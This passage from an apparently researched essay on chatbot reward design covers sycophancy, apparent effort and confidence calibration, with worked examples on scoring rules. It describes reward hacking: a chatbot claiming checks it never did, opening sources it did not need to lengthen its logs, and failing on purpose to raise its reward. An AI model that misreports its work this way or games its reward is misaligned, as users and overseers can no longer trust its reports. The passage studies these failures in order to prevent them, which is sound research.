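Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead in reward falls from 1.39 to −0.49. Independent raters would reverse the bias in this case without anyone measuring agreement. They would help much less with a misconception that most people share. They would not help at all if raters favour agreement because it seems supportive, regardless of their own beliefs.

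Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. A fair test would have prompt authors and independent raters judge the same answers. Comparing existing datasets is not enough, because they also differ in their topics, users and models. Independent raters have a disadvantage outside factual questions, because the prompt author usually knows better what they needed.

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, would change the question that raters answer. He argues that asking which answer is better mixes many considerations, including how agreeable the answer is, while asking what is wrong with an answer produces errors that someone can check one by one. The paper contains no experiments. Cheng assumes that people can find errors reliably, but Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. Asking for errors would probably work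 best if raters had sources to check against. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may still require positive judgements.

### Grading outcomes and records of work

To avoid rewarding apparent effort, a developer can grade the chatbot's result instead of its account of the work. For example, the developer can run a program against tests or compare the solution to an equation with an answer key. Remarks such as "I checked every figure twice" then don't affect the grade.

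Suppose raters add 0.3 to the reward for that remark, and real checking raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 70%. Under the raters' reward, the chatbot gains 0.3 by making the remark without checking anything. Under a reward for correctness, the remark adds nothing and checking adds 0.1 on average. With RLCR, an honest chatbot gains slightly more from checking, because its expected reward rises from $0.6^2=0.36$ to $0.7^2=0.49$.

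When the result is hard to grade, a developer can use records of the work instead. A chatbot that runs code or opens web pages leaves a log, and a program can compare the log with what the response claims. The log is better for catching false claims than for measuring quality. If each opened source earned a reward, the chatbot would learn to open sources it didn't need, and the length of the log would become a new proxy. Reasoning that uses no tools is harder to verify, because the only record is text the chatbot wrote.

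Rewarding outcomes doesn't by itself make responses look less laborious. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model used 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 for the model trained on correctness alone, mostly because it analysed its own uncertainty, which improved its calibration. None of this tests apparent effort directly. Researchers would have to train one chatbot on ratings of full responses and another on outcomes or logs, then count how often each claims work it didn't do.

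### When there is no answer to check

The main objection to changing the feedback is that most of these methods need a correct answer or a checkable outcome. Developers use learned rewards mostly where they have neither, for example when a user asks for advice, an essay or comfort. Tan and colleagues limit their theory to answers that are either completely right or completely wrong.

One response is to break a long answer into claims. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method that attaches a confidence score to every sentence, has a judge decide whether the sentence is true, and then applies the logarithmic score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on factual accuracy in long answers, compares its method with two rewards based on fact-checking. One uses VeriScore, a measure of factuality, and the other looks up evidence and gives a pass or fail. The VeriScore reward also includes terms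 for detail and relevance, because a chatbot could otherwise score well by saying very little. A reward for detail could easily bring back some of the preference for length.

These methods bring back a judge as well, and a proper scoring rule then rewards the chatbot for predicting the judge. Suppose a judge accepts every correct claim and 30% of incorrect ones. For a claim with a 60% chance of being true, the best stated confidence is

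$$0.6+0.4\times0.3=72\%$$

If the judge also accepts 60% of incorrect claims that agree with the user, the chatbot scores best by stating 84% confidence in claims that agree with the user. The judge's leniency towards agreement therefore makes the chatbot overconfident.

A developer might instead add the Brier score to an ordinary learned reward on the questions that do have answers. The learned reward's own preference for confidence would still have some effect. If it pays $\gamma$ per unit of stated confidence and the Brier score has weight $k$, the chatbot chooses $q$ to maximise

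$$\gamma q-k(q-p)^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=p+\frac{\gamma}{2k}$$

With $\gamma=0.2$ and $k=1$, the model overstates its confidence by ten percentage points. A larger $k$ reduces the error, but the reward for a correct answer must grow with it, or the model can again increase its reward by failing deliberately.

The approach would be far more useful if calibration learned on checkable questions carried over to open-ended ones. The evidence so far shows transfer between kinds of checkable question. RLCR improved calibration on new datasets, but Damani and colleagues still consider the error high, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers. Rewarding Doubt transferred to medical questions but not to everyday reasoning. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested a larger shift, from training on questions with one answer to testing on questions with several.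 Calibration error was 0.178, compared with 0.532 for the original model and 0.106 for a model trained on questions with several answers. They suggest that the method could extend to free text, but did not test this.

It isn't clear what 70% confidence in a piece of advice would mean, since there may be no fact that makes the advice right or wrong. Confidence could still be calibrated for the factual claims within the advice and for predictions about what will happen if the user follows it.

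Calibrating a model's stated confidence number also leaves the tone of its answer unchanged. LACIE (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to capturing the confidence readers perceive. According to Bani-Harouni and colleagues, it trains a speaker model based on how confident a simulated listener finds its answers, so wording counts as well as numbers. Its calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.12, much higher than Rewarding Doubt's 0.023, but it addresses a harder problem. It also needs a listener that judges confidence as people do, which scoring a stated number does not require.
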